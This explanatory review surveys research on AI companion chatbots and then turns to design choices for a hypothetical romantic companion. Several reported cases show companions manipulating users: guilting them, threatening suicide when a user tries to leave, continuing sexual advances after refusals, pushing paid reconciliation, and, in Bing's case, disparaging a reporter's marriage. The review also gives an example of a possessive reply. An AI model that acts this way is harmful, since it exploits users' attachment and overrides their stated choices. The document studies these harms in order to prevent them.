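To see whether attachment grows over time, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship. They used a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal calculations that corresponds to a kind of behaviour. Adding it changes the model's internal state *h*:

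h′ = h + λv

Here *v* is the relationship-seeking direction and λ is the dose. At λ = +1 the chatbot joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have had experiences and acted as though it cared about the user. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it behaved as usual.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five doses. They also randomized whether each person discussed emotional or political topics and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study.

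People with a relationship-seeking chatbot reported more sadness when conversations ended, the study's measure of separation distress, scoring six points higher on a 100-point scale than people whose chatbot avoided relationships. They also scored ten points higher on feeling understood and six points higher on wanting to seek AI companionship in future. They rated their chatbot 11 points more engaging than the other group did in the first session, but only four points more by the twentieth. Separation distress rose over the month, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

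Kirk and colleagues compare this to the split between "liking" and "wanting" in addiction research. In the study, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Relationship-seeking behaviour produced about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people exposed to it, an increase of roughly four percentage points, and one for every 11 when people also discussed emotional topics. These cases are patterns in people's ratings, not diagnoses of addiction.

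The study found no corresponding change in mental health. The estimated effect of relationship-seeking on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. This practically rules out a large average effect in either direction over a month, though a few people could still have been seriously harmed. People felt slightly better just after talking to the warmer chatbot, but that benefit also faded.

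Engagement and attachment both peaked at about λ = 0.5, and the most intense version put people off. A company that tunes its chatbot to maximise engagement could therefore end up near the setting that creates the most attachment, even without intending to make users dependent. The median general-purpose model released in 2025 was already at about λ = 0.28.

Whether a companion remembered personal details made surprisingly little difference to attachment, though memory may matter more later in the relationship. In interviews for *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), nearly everyone who had bonded with an AI was distressed at the thought of losing their shared memories.

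The trial had no romantic persona, sexual content or subscription, and ten minutes a day is little compared with the hours some companion users spend. It also tested several behaviours together, so it can't show whether, for example, claims of lived experience do more harm than jokes. The comparison group's chatbot was unusually cold, so the differences are probably larger than they would be against an ordinary chatbot.

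### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Four of the 11 authors worked at OpenAI and the others at MIT. The study's best-known result didn't come from the randomised part, though people often cite the study as evidence that chatbots make people lonely.

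The researchers randomly assigned each participant a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, emotionally engaging voice) and a type of topic (personal, non-personal or the participant's own choice). At the end, people in both voice groups were less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. People given personal topics were lonelier than those who chose their own, but also less dependent. All these differences were small. For loneliness, the coefficients were 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4.

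Even these comparisons need caution, because the researchers adjusted them for daily time spent with the chatbot, which the format itself affected. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can distort a randomised comparison.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. Heavy use may have caused this, but the researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use, so the cause could also run the other way. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. To find out, researchers would have to limit use for some people, chosen at random.

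The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and saw other people slightly less, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The two four-week trials changed different things about the chatbot, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Kirk and colleagues varied whether the chatbot behaved as though it had a relationship with the user, and found that a warmer chatbot increased attachment. Fang and colleagues mostly varied how ChatGPT sounded and kept its existing safeguards, and in their trial a more expressive voice went with less dependence than text. A pleasant voice may be less of a problem than a chatbot that claims to care, so "human-like" is probably too broad a category for a rule about companion apps.

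### Companions that ask for care

The trials left out much of what happens in a romantic app. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), 16 people, nearly all aged 18 to 25, described relationships they had had with AI companions. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. At least five had dated a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT rather than a character in a companion app.

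Several companions had asked their users for care. When one man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. Another companion repeatedly asked a woman whether she really loved it and didn't accept her answers.

Some companions also discouraged users from leaving. One Character.AI character, which a user had based on a mentally ill character from a book, threatened suicide when a woman tried to end the relationship. She said the threat frightened her even though she knew he wasn't real. The company hadn't written the character, but its software produced the threat and no safeguard stopped it. On another app, a woman's companion would block her after an argument. Winning him back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more. This is one user's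 account and doesn't show that the company planned the arguments.

Two women described AI companions that continued making sexual advances after the women had refused. One told her companion that she disliked how it turned every topic towards sex. They argued, and it told her sexuality was part of its nature. The other told a character to stop, and it apologised and then started again. The failure in both cases was that the refusal had no lasting effect. A filter that blocks explicit content for everyone would prevent some of this, but would also remove content that other adults want.

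Chen and Hiniker call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns" because they use people's habits of looking after a relationship to benefit the product. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, had already proposed, as hypotheses for others to test, that an anxious companion or one whose relationship has no natural end could reduce users' autonomy. The farewell experiments tested a small part of this idea, and the reply in which the companion claimed to need the user was the least effective of the five. But the participants were strangers to Jessie and had little reason to feel guilty about leaving, so the same reply might work much better on someone who had talked to a companion for six months.

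Caring for a partner can be good for people, so a companion that asks for care isn't necessarily harmful. But Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) point out in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* that a chatbot has no real needs. They argue that its users therefore miss the benefits of negotiating with a partner and making sacrifices for one.

Chen and Hiniker's interviews with sixteen people can't show how common any of this is. They recruited through social media, some participants had already posted about their relationships, and all of them chose which chats to share. Chen and Hiniker cite a 2026 randomised trial, *Love, Actually?*, as finding that relationships with AI companions take time and energy away from human relationships for some groups. That would be more direct evidence of displacement than their interviews.

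### Teenagers' posts

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, looked for overreliance among teenagers in 3,930 Reddit posts. The posts described comfort, a chance to explore identity and practice for difficult conversations, but also dependence, trouble at school and characters that drifted into unwanted romance or sex. Users felt guilt, obligation or grief even when they knew the companion was artificial, so a reminder alone that the character is an AI is unlikely to prevent attachment.

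A language model estimated from each post whether its author was a teenager, and nobody verified their ages. More importantly, Namvarpour and colleagues searched for words linked to attachment, distress and overuse, and told the model that extracted quotations to prioritize dependence. These choices are sensible for learning what overreliance looks like, but they mean the study can't show how many teenagers experience it.

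### Overreliance in real conversations

Chat logs avoid some of these problems because they record what people wrote to the companion. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, examined 114 conversations that 110 adults donated from Character.AI and Replika. They listed 14 behaviours relevant to emotional overreliance and recorded harm separately, since a person can rely heavily on a chatbot without being harmed.

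At least one sign of overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Observable harm appeared in 10.5% of conversations, or about 12. Even if all 12 also contained signs of overreliance, more than 80% of the conversations with such signs showed no harm. An app that intervened at every sign would interrupt many people who showed no harm. Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to patterns that recur or occur together, such as dependence, distress and little other support.

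These percentages may also not hold for all users. Of the 303 people in the original survey, 167 agreed to donate data, and those with the most troubling chats may have been less willing. The researchers excluded 41 transcripts that were purely role-play, although role-play is a large part of what people do on Character.AI. Among users whose logs had usable dates, half had two sessions or fewer, too few to show dependence developing. Chat logs also can't show lost sleep or neglected friends unless the user mentions them.

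### Evidence of benefit

Some of the better evidence for AI companions comes from researchers who also criticise them. De Freitas and colleagues report that in their earlier experiments, companions reduced loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. In one study, people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. The four-week British trial found no improvement in social health, but the findings don't contradict each other. Relief may be real but brief, or it may depend on how lonely people are to begin with.

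Two studies of chatbots with narrower purposes also reported benefits. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reported a randomised trial in which adults who had been through a breakup had a sustained fall in distress after one session with a chatbot that helped them rethink their beliefs. The comparison group only filled in questionnaires, so part of the benefit may have come from getting any attention. Petrova (2026), in *Therapists test an AI dating simulator to help chronically single men*, described an experiment in which men who completed a guided three-month dating simulation became less lonely and less distressed, but men who found it useless may have dropped out before the end. Both products had a goal and an end point, which most companion apps lack, so these results are weak evidence about an open-ended relationship with Mara.

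Many users of ordinary companions say they benefit too. An autistic participant in Chen and Hiniker's study said that being able to relate to his companion helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners and found that 25.4% reported a net benefit and 3.0% a net harm. The benefits included support at any hour and less loneliness.

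The eight-to-one ratio of benefit to harm in these posts may not hold among users, because the posts came from a community whose rules aim to keep it supportive, and the researchers could collect only the top-ranked ones. Suppose that companions leave 200 people better off and 200 worse off. If 40% of those who are better off and 5% of those who are worse off write a popular post, there will be 80 posts about benefit and 10 about harm, even though benefit and harm are equally common among users.

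A forum for people trying to quit would probably distort the picture in the other direction. A larger sample from the same forum wouldn't help, because the same kinds of people would still be missing. The Reddit study also had some measurement error. A language model classified the posts, and a second model agreed with it only moderately. The posts are good evidence that some people value these relationships highly. To estimate how many do, researchers would need to follow a random sample of users, including those who leave.

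The same person can also experience both benefit and harm. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study that combined interviews with two years of Reddit data. Users felt supported, but their posts also showed more signs of distress. The companions may have contributed to that distress, or people may have turned to them because their lives were getting harder.

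### Which features have causal evidence against them

| Feature | Best evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative replies to goodbyes | Randomised experiments | People stay longer without enjoying it more |
| Relationship-seeking behaviour | Four-week randomised trial | More attachment, no average change in wellbeing |
| Memory of earlier chats | Same trial | Little effect on attachment within a month |
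| Expressive voice | Randomised trial, with adjustment for time spent | Slightly less loneliness and dependence than text |
| Long daily use | Correlation | Goes with loneliness and dependence; cause unclear |
| Pleas for care during a relationship, threats at a breakup | Interviews | Occurs; frequency and effects unknown |
| Sexual advances after a refusal | Interviews | Same |

The case against manipulative replies to a user's goodbye is the clearest, because they override a choice the user has just stated. That is objectionable even without proof of lasting psychological damage. The case against relationship-seeking behaviour is weaker, because some attachment may be what the user wants. The lack of experiments on sexual advances after a refusal matters less, because a company can know without them that its product should respect a refusal.

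A filter added after launch would do little about the first two features, because a message like "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" contains nothing it would block.

The evidence on who is most at risk is mostly correlational. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who had used companion chatbots before ended up more dependent on ChatGPT, and people with a stronger tendency towards attachment ended up lonelier. Older participants were slightly more likely to become dependent. ICT Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* describes a Stanford study of 1,131 Character.AI users that also suggests vulnerable people are most at risk. Fewer than 12% of the users in the study named companionship as their main reason for using the app, so a company can't identify people at risk just by asking new users why they joined.

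The largest gap in this research concerns teenagers. The farewell experiments and the British trial included only adults, and the average participant in the OpenAI and MIT trial was almost 40. Teenagers are still learning how relationships work, which is a good reason to worry, but the evidence about them so far consists mainly of surveys, individual cases and their own posts.

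## What happens when safeguards reach users who are already attached

A safeguard added after launch can change a companion that someone already loves. Researchers could not ethically take away thousands of people's companions to study the effect, but companies have done something close to that several times. These changes are natural experiments, because researchers can compare users before and after an event they did not control.

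| Change | Warning | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Replika removes erotic role-play, February 2023 | None | After seven weeks, for people who had joined before February |
| OpenAI replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5, August 2025 | Almost none | Within days, for paying users |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025 | 27 days | None |
| OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days | None |

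### Replika without erotic role-play

In early February 2023, Replika characters that had long joined in erotic role-play began refusing it and changing the subject. Luka, the company behind the app, did not announce the change, according to PC Gamer. Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old who had designated his Replika, Lily Rose, his wife, called her "a shell of her former self", as Tong reported in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023).

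Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told Tong that neither Italy's order against the app nor pressure from investors had prompted the company to remove the feature. The order is still the most likely trigger, because users had complained about unwanted sexual advances since 2021 and Luka had kept the feature.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day and positive posts from 24 to 60. The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. It had fallen by about one point around the same date in 2022, and it fell by four around another Replika update in June 2023. The rise is therefore unlikely to be explained by the time of year or a general dislike of updates.

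Posts containing phrases such as "I want to die" or "I feel alone" increased from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. A list of phrases is a crude measure of mental health, so the researchers also read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression. Only 34 explicitly described a struggle with mental health, but in 32 of those the writer blamed changes to their Replika. The study didn't follow the same people over time, so it can't show how many became ill or how long their distress lasted.

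The word "refund" appeared in 3 posts before the change and 321 after it. Luka therefore had a commercial reason to undo the change as well as a humane one. On 24 March it let people who had joined before 1 February switch back to the old version. According to Tong's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*, Kuyda wrote that the only way to make up for these users' loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Butterworth switched Lily Rose back at three in the morning and was delighted, but soon worried that the developers would neglect the old model.

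Luka's remedy fitted the users' complaint better than the regulator's, since a person's sign-up date is no evidence of their age.

The grief also doesn't show that the earlier product was safe. Some users who complained in 2021 said their Replikas had pursued erotic role-play after they declined it, and some reviewers said this happened even though they had told the app they were underage, according to Motherboard. Some people may have been relieved when the advances stopped, but they had less reason to post about it.

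### Testing the option to go back

De Freitas and colleagues also ran an experiment, which gives better evidence of cause than the Reddit posts do. They asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update that either left the companion unchanged or made it cold, so that it rejected the user's attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that they could return to the original version.

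People who imagined a cold companion scored 51 on a 100-point scale of mourning, compared with 8 for those who imagined no change. The option to go back lowered the first group's score only to 39. Among those who imagined no change, the same option raised the score from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change.

In another experiment, people predicted some sense of loss even when an imagined update improved the companion. Predicted mourning averaged 14 with no change, 21 when the companion became better at understanding language, and 40 when it could love hundreds of other users at once. People may cope better or worse with a real update.

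### Teenagers leaving Character.AI

Character.AI gave teenagers almost four weeks' notice before ending open-ended chat, and set a daily time limit in the meantime. Fortune (2025) reported that the company promised them other ways to use its characters, such as making videos and stories. It later introduced "Stories", in which teenagers make choices in a structured plot, according to YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens*. This restored some interaction with the characters, but not open-ended chat.

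Some teenagers were upset by the restriction. One 13-year-old said she was losing the memories she had with her chatbots, and another teenager wrote of crying for days, according to WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reported that Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that detaching too quickly could put some young people at risk of self-harm or suicide. No study appears to have tested her prediction by measuring teenagers' wellbeing before and after the restriction.

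The notice period would have made such a study possible. Researchers could have surveyed 16- and 17-year-old users in early November and again in the new year, and compared them with users aged 18 and 19, who kept their access. Without a comparison group, they might have mistaken the effects of exams or winter for effects of the restriction.

The restriction also ended uses that had little to do with romance or distress. The Conversation's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026) describes creative and playful experiments that young users could no longer continue. Any assessment of the restriction's drawbacks should include those losses.

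### GPT-4o, removed twice

Some people had formed relationships with GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for 15 months. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. *Friend or Tool?* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the new model's tone as noticeably more "muted" and says a backlash forced a partial reversal within 24 hours.

The change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 was mainly a product upgrade, so it is a weaker test of late safeguards than the Replika case. It was also partly a safety change, since OpenAI presented lower emotional reliance on the chatbot as one of GPT-5's improvements. The clearer safeguard came in September, when OpenAI confirmed that it could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model even if the user had chosen GPT-4o.

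*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from nine days in August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One user wrote that her companion, Rui, was no longer himself without it. But attachment was far from universal even among campaign participants, and the posts came from only 381 accounts.

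The proportion also depends on where and when researchers look. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Both studies describe the protest, but without a baseline from before the change, they can't show how much distress the replacement caused.

OpenAI handled the second removal differently. On 29 January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had responded to users' feedback by improving the personality of newer models and adding controls for warmth. According to OpenAI's help page, business and education customers could keep GPT-4o inside custom chatbots until 3 April.

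Judging by the 0.1% figure, the protesters were probably a small minority, though on a service as large as ChatGPT they could still number several hundred thousand. The figure may also understate demand if it counts free users who couldn't select the model.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) is the longest record of the protest, covering 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February, so two weeks' notice did not prevent a backlash. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 29% cited users' rights or fair treatment (a post could give two reasons).

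Lai's results also suggest that people objected to how OpenAI made the change as well as to what they lost. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", 52% also made claims about rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no language about losing a choice. Giving users a choice might therefore calm a protest over a new model's style. Offering a choice about a safeguard is harder, because the people most at risk may be the ones who turn it off.

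### Had empathy fallen?

Many protesters said the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this claim with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, self-harm and romantic attachment. They ran each script five times on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, producing 2,100 replies. An automated judge scored the replies from 1 to 10 using definitions based on clinical psychology.

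| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough that they could be due to chance. The newer models were better at detecting crises, most clearly in some conversations. When a simulated minor began to disclose self-harm, GPT-4o's score fell to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. The newer models were worse at avoiding advice that should come from a professional. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

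This is useful evidence that a model people mourned could be worse at noticing danger, but weaker evidence that the protesters were wrong about empathy. All three models scored close to the top of the scale, which leaves little room to detect a difference. The test had no shared history between user and model, and the user's messages were fixed in advance, so they couldn't change in response to a reply that felt cold. Keeman and Keeman also tested GPT-5-mini through an API, rather than the full GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. They suggest, without having asked any users, that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy.

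### The argument that delay adds harm

These cases suggest that adding a safeguard late can harm users in two ways. Some users suffer harm that an earlier safeguard could have prevented. Others become attached to the companion as it is, so the safeguard takes away something that later users never had. As more people become attached, the change causes more distress and puts more subscriptions at risk, which gives the company a reason to weaken or withdraw the safeguard. Naito similarly argues that attachment shortens the period in which companies and regulators can intervene effectively, though posts from two days can't show how that period shrinks over time.

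The Replika study supports the first part of this argument fairly well, because it compared dated posts with posts from another year and from around another update. A stronger test would compare people who joined in January 2023 with people who joined in late February, after Luka had removed erotic role-play. If losing an established relationship causes the distress, the later group should have reported much less of it. No study appears to have made this comparison.

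The argument applies better to some safeguards than others. In a further experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, removing erotic role-play or making a companion cold disrupted its perceived identity more than removing its facial expressions. A helpline notice or a button for reporting bad replies doesn't change the character, so adding one late probably causes little grief. A company has more reason to settle limits on romance, warmth or availability before launch.

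There is less evidence about companies retreating from safeguards. OpenAI and Luka reversed the two changes that came with little or no warning and affected paying adults. The two changes that lasted came with notice, but they also differed in other ways. Character.AI faced lawsuits over children's deaths, and by OpenAI's figures few people still used GPT-4o. Four events are too few to show whether notice made the difference. OpenAI's response in 2026 suggests that a company can also retreat less obviously, by removing the old model but making its successors warmer.

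Most of the evidence about users comes from people who chose to speak publicly. The accounts Wu studied posted about ten times each on average, and people indifferent to GPT-4o had no reason to use a hashtag for saving it. But interest in platform changes extends beyond these campaigns. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi, 2026) examined 3,383 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 by people describing romantic relationships with AI. Over time, the discussion moved from intimacy towards platform rules, technical problems and consequences in users' lives.

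The effect of a safeguard is even harder to isolate when it arrives alongside other changes. 404 Media reported on Character.AI users who were angry about advertisements, usage limits and a smaller choice of models as well as guardrails. Counting all that anger as opposition to safety would let the company blame its safeguards for anger that its commercial decisions caused.

### Where users went, and whether harm fell

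The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that after Character.AI announced its restriction, teenagers filled Reddit threads with requests for alternatives, and smaller developers tried to attract them. No study appears to have counted how many switched apps, or compared the safeguards on their old and new apps. Others may have stayed by giving a false age. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, a 2026 study of young Character.AI users, mentions anecdotal evidence that young people still get access.

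Migration reduces the benefit of a restriction but doesn't necessarily cancel it. Suppose that *m* is the share of excluded teenagers who move to other apps, and that those apps are *k* times as likely to harm each of them. Leaving aside distress at the change and any lost benefits, the restriction reduces total harm if:

m × k < 1

If the other apps are twice as harmful, the restriction still helps as long as fewer than half of the teenagers move to them. If they are five times as harmful, it helps only if fewer than a fifth do. Nobody has measured the relative harm of the other apps or the share of teenagers who move to them.

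GPT-4o's supporters rarely talked about moving to another service. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. Lai attributes this to users seeing their companion as inseparable from the model, so that another service couldn't provide the same one. But people who had already moved would have had less reason to keep posting, so they are probably underrepresented in the hashtag's posts. Lai also cites a study that found some users of Soulmate, another companion app, tried to recreate their companions elsewhere when it closed.

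It is also largely unknown whether the changes reduced harm. No study appears to have measured whether fewer children encountered sexual content on Replika after February 2023. For Character.AI, there is no evidence on whether the excluded teenagers became safer. The GPT comparison suggests that newer models detect danger sooner, but it used scripts and did not measure whether fewer real users were harmed.

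## How an intimate or romantic chatbot could be designed for safety from the start

Before launch, a company can limit a companion's affection, sexual content or availability without taking anything away from people who have grown attached to it. eSafety's *AI companions information sheet educators* (2025) recommends embedding safeguards at the design stage and throughout development and deployment. For a romantic companion like Daniel's Mara, early choices limit later ones. If the company trains the model to keep people talking, every later rule about letting them leave has to work against that training.

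Most of the guidance comes from conceptual papers rather than tests of finished products. Knox and colleagues link harmful traits of companions to possible causes, such as commercial incentives, and to possible harms, such as reduced autonomy. They set a high standard by defining harm relative to both having no companion and having a more responsibly designed one. Under this definition, Mara could leave Daniel better off than no companion would and still harm him, if a version without her diary would have served him better.

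Namvarpour and colleagues use a framework called CARE (comprehensive needs, attachment-awareness, respectful empathy and ease of exit). It covers whether a feature suits people with different needs, whether it exploits attachment, whether it is warm without being misleading, and whether users can leave without pressure.

### Who may use the product

Mara is for adults only. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) describes a project whose participants agreed that AI systems for teenagers should not be sexual or romantic, even in role-play. They thought the potential harm was high and the benefits were weak or available elsewhere.

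The company could check ages at sign-up or only before unlocking romantic features. In Mara's case romance is the whole product, so the check belongs at sign-up. People may not want to show an identity document to an app that will also hold their sexual conversations. Using an outside company that reports only whether someone is an adult would keep the document separate from the conversations.

The company might also consider excluding people with depression. That would turn away some who say companions help them, and encourage others to lie on the screening form. It would also miss people whose circumstances change, since a user could answer every question truthfully on Monday and be in danger by Sunday. Fraser and colleagues treat vulnerability as something everyone experiences to different degrees at different times. The safeguards therefore have to work for any adult user, whenever they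 become vulnerable.

### What the training rewards

Developers can train a model by scoring its replies and making high-scoring ones more likely. The simplest score for a companion is engagement, such as the number of messages a user sends. The developers of XiaoIce, a popular chatbot, explicitly optimised it for engagement, according to Knox and colleagues.

User ratings reward flattery, though they seem safer. Knox and colleagues cite research in which even carefully collected ratings from professionals encouraged models to agree too readily. A score based on users' wellbeing would be closest to the real goal, but wellbeing changes slowly and for many reasons. A warmer chatbot had no average effect on it in the four-week British trial, so wellbeing would be a poor guide to which of two replies is better.

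A more practical approach is to score replies for quality and penalise or forbid specific kinds of harm. Chai told eSafety that it used a "Family Friendly Score" during fine-tuning to penalise toxic replies. A company could penalise replies that encourage isolation in the same way, but it would first need a reliable way to recognise them.

The choice of training examples matters as much as the score. If Mara's company fine-tuned her on users' longest conversations, it would be training her for engagement, even if nobody had chosen that goal.

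### Which personas and relationships to allow

*Frictionless Love* (2026), a study of the roles AI companions play, recommends that developers define each role explicitly and match safeguards to it. For example, a mentor might help the user set goals, while a romantic partner would need careful limits to avoid unhealthy dependence.

It is harder to decide how much of a character users may write themselves. Character.AI has hosted a character called "possessive boyfriend", and Knox and colleagues note that people may want insecure or controlling characters modelled on fiction they admire. Banning such characters would spoil the story for adults who understand that it is fiction. But a possessive character may also respond to the user's real friends and plans.

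Mara's company could allow jealousy in a scene that Daniel starts and can stop, and keep it out of notifications and replies about real people. This works only if the app can tell fiction from reality, which the companion apps in MIRROR-Eval often seemed unable to do. Some limits are easier to justify, such as Nomi's block on certain words and descriptions to stop users from creating characters who appear to be children.

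The chatbot's role should also stay the same until the user changes it. Daniel chose a girlfriend, but if a user chooses a friend, the chatbot shouldn't start flirting.

### Sex, consent and refusal

The company can exclude sexual content, allow it within limits or allow anything legal. Excluding it is the easiest rule to explain, but removes something many adults want from a romantic app. Letting users decide everything also has problems. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that users were themselves unsure whether role-play involving coercion, abuse or taboo relationships was acceptable, and argues that platforms have to set and enforce some boundaries. Mara's designers might allow erotic talk between adult characters, ban anything involving minors, and leave scenes of coercion off unless the user turns them on.

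A user's refusal should still apply after the conversation ends, which it didn't for two women in Chen and Hiniker's study. If Daniel says he doesn't want sexual messages, the app should store that as a setting and check every later reply against it. Only Daniel should be able to change the setting, and Mara should never ask him to. For images, Chen and Hiniker describe a feature on the dating app Bumble that automatically blurs nudity and lets the recipient decide whether to look.

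It is less clear when Mara should refuse Daniel. Knox and colleagues worry that a companion that tolerates abuse could make abuse seem normal, and they suggest temporary timeouts after hostile exchanges. But a timeout could distress an attached user, or make money for the company if the user has to pay to win the companion back. So Mara's timeouts should be short and clearly explained, and Daniel should not be able to pay to end one.

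### Claims to feelings or need

A companion chatbot could be designed to remind its user in every reply that it is software, or to say that it lay awake missing him. Knox and colleagues recommend that companions avoid expressing fear, suffering or vulnerability by default, and suggest reassurances such as "I don't experience distress when offline". They also cite an experiment in which people were more likely to leave a robot on if it objected to being switched off. Many said they felt compassion for it. A companion that seems to dread being alone could put similar pressure on someone who wants to go to bed.

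But bluntness can also fail the user. *CompanionSafe* (2026), which sets out safety tests for companions, counts false claims of sentience as misinformation, but it also counts dismissing the user's feelings or the significance of the relationship as a failure. If Daniel asks whether Mara missed him, she could reply: "I'm an AI, so I don't miss people between chats. I'm glad you're back, though. How did the review go?"

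A strict designer would remove even the greeting "I'm glad you're back" because it claims a feeling. Namvarpour and colleagues would allow a companion some emotional nuance as long as it doesn't claim consciousness or make the user responsible for its needs. The greeting could stay under that standard, but the designer would have to remove Mara's diary, which makes her seem busy while the app is closed, or clearly label it as fiction.

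Knox and colleagues allow an exception for designers who genuinely believe their system deserves moral protection. They also allow one for products such as AI pets, whose benefit may depend on people wanting to look after them, provided the benefit clearly outweighs the harm.

### The cancelled dinner

One evening Daniel writes, "I'm cancelling dinner with my sister to stay with you." If the company trained Mara for engagement, she might reply, "I was hoping you'd say that. I've waited all day to have you to myself." If it trained her to support human relationships, she might reply, "I'd enjoy that, and I'll also be here after dinner. Are you just tired, or did something happen with your sister?"

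Suppose that the first reply leads to 30 more messages on average and the second to 10. A score that counts messages favours the first. The company could add a penalty:

score = expected messages − penalty × h

Here *h* is 1 if a reply encourages the user to give up time with other people, and 0 if it doesn't. With a penalty of 10, the possessive reply still scores higher, at 20 to the supportive reply's 10. The penalty has to exceed 20 before training favours the supportive reply, and it would have to be larger still for a more seductive possessive reply. The company could avoid this problem by rejecting every possessive reply whatever its score, but it would then depend entirely on its ability to detect them.

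Training isn't the only layer involved:

- **System prompt:** An instruction to support the user's plans with friends and family could produce the second reply even from a model trained for engagement, though its effect might fade in a long conversation.
- **Memory:** The app may have stored that Daniel has cancelled on his sister twice this month, or that she frightens him. Either fact should change the reply.
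- **Output check:** A classifier could block "to have you to myself" before Daniel sees it.
- **Interface:** An offer to unlock a "special evening" would undo a supportive reply.

The company could test both trained models with and without the system prompt instruction to find out whether the training or the instruction makes the difference. If the instruction prevents the possessive reply at message 5 but not at message 60, it has only been hiding a problem in the training.

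Dropping the engagement target might not be enough either. Knox and colleagues quote an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a married reporter that he wasn't happily married because he wasn't with the chatbot. They suggest that models can pick up jealousy from human writing in their training data. The company therefore has to test for possessiveness even if nobody designed the chatbot to be possessive.

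Namvarpour and colleagues propose keeping such rules together in a "companion harness", software around the model that manages its memory, persona and permissions and checks each reply. Daniel could see and change some of the controls. Many of the components exist, but researchers have mostly studied them separately.

The supportive rule could be irritating or even harmful if the app applied it mechanically. Daniel's sister may be cruel to him, or he may just want a quiet night. Mara should ask once and accept his answer. Knox and colleagues distinguish what a person wants now from what they want to want, as when a smoker who hopes to quit asks for a cigarette. During set-up, the app could ask Daniel whether he would like encouragement to keep plans with other people, so that a later nudge would serve a preference he stated himself.

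Mara can be warm while supporting Daniel's relationships with other people. For users who are going out, Knox and colleagues suggest "Enjoy your time with friends! I'll be here when you get back." *CompanionSafe* counts it as a failure if a companion in an established relationship expresses love for someone else. Mara can therefore be faithful to Daniel in the story without asking the same of him. But if he asks whether the same software is talking to other people, she should tell him the truth.

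### What the companion remembers

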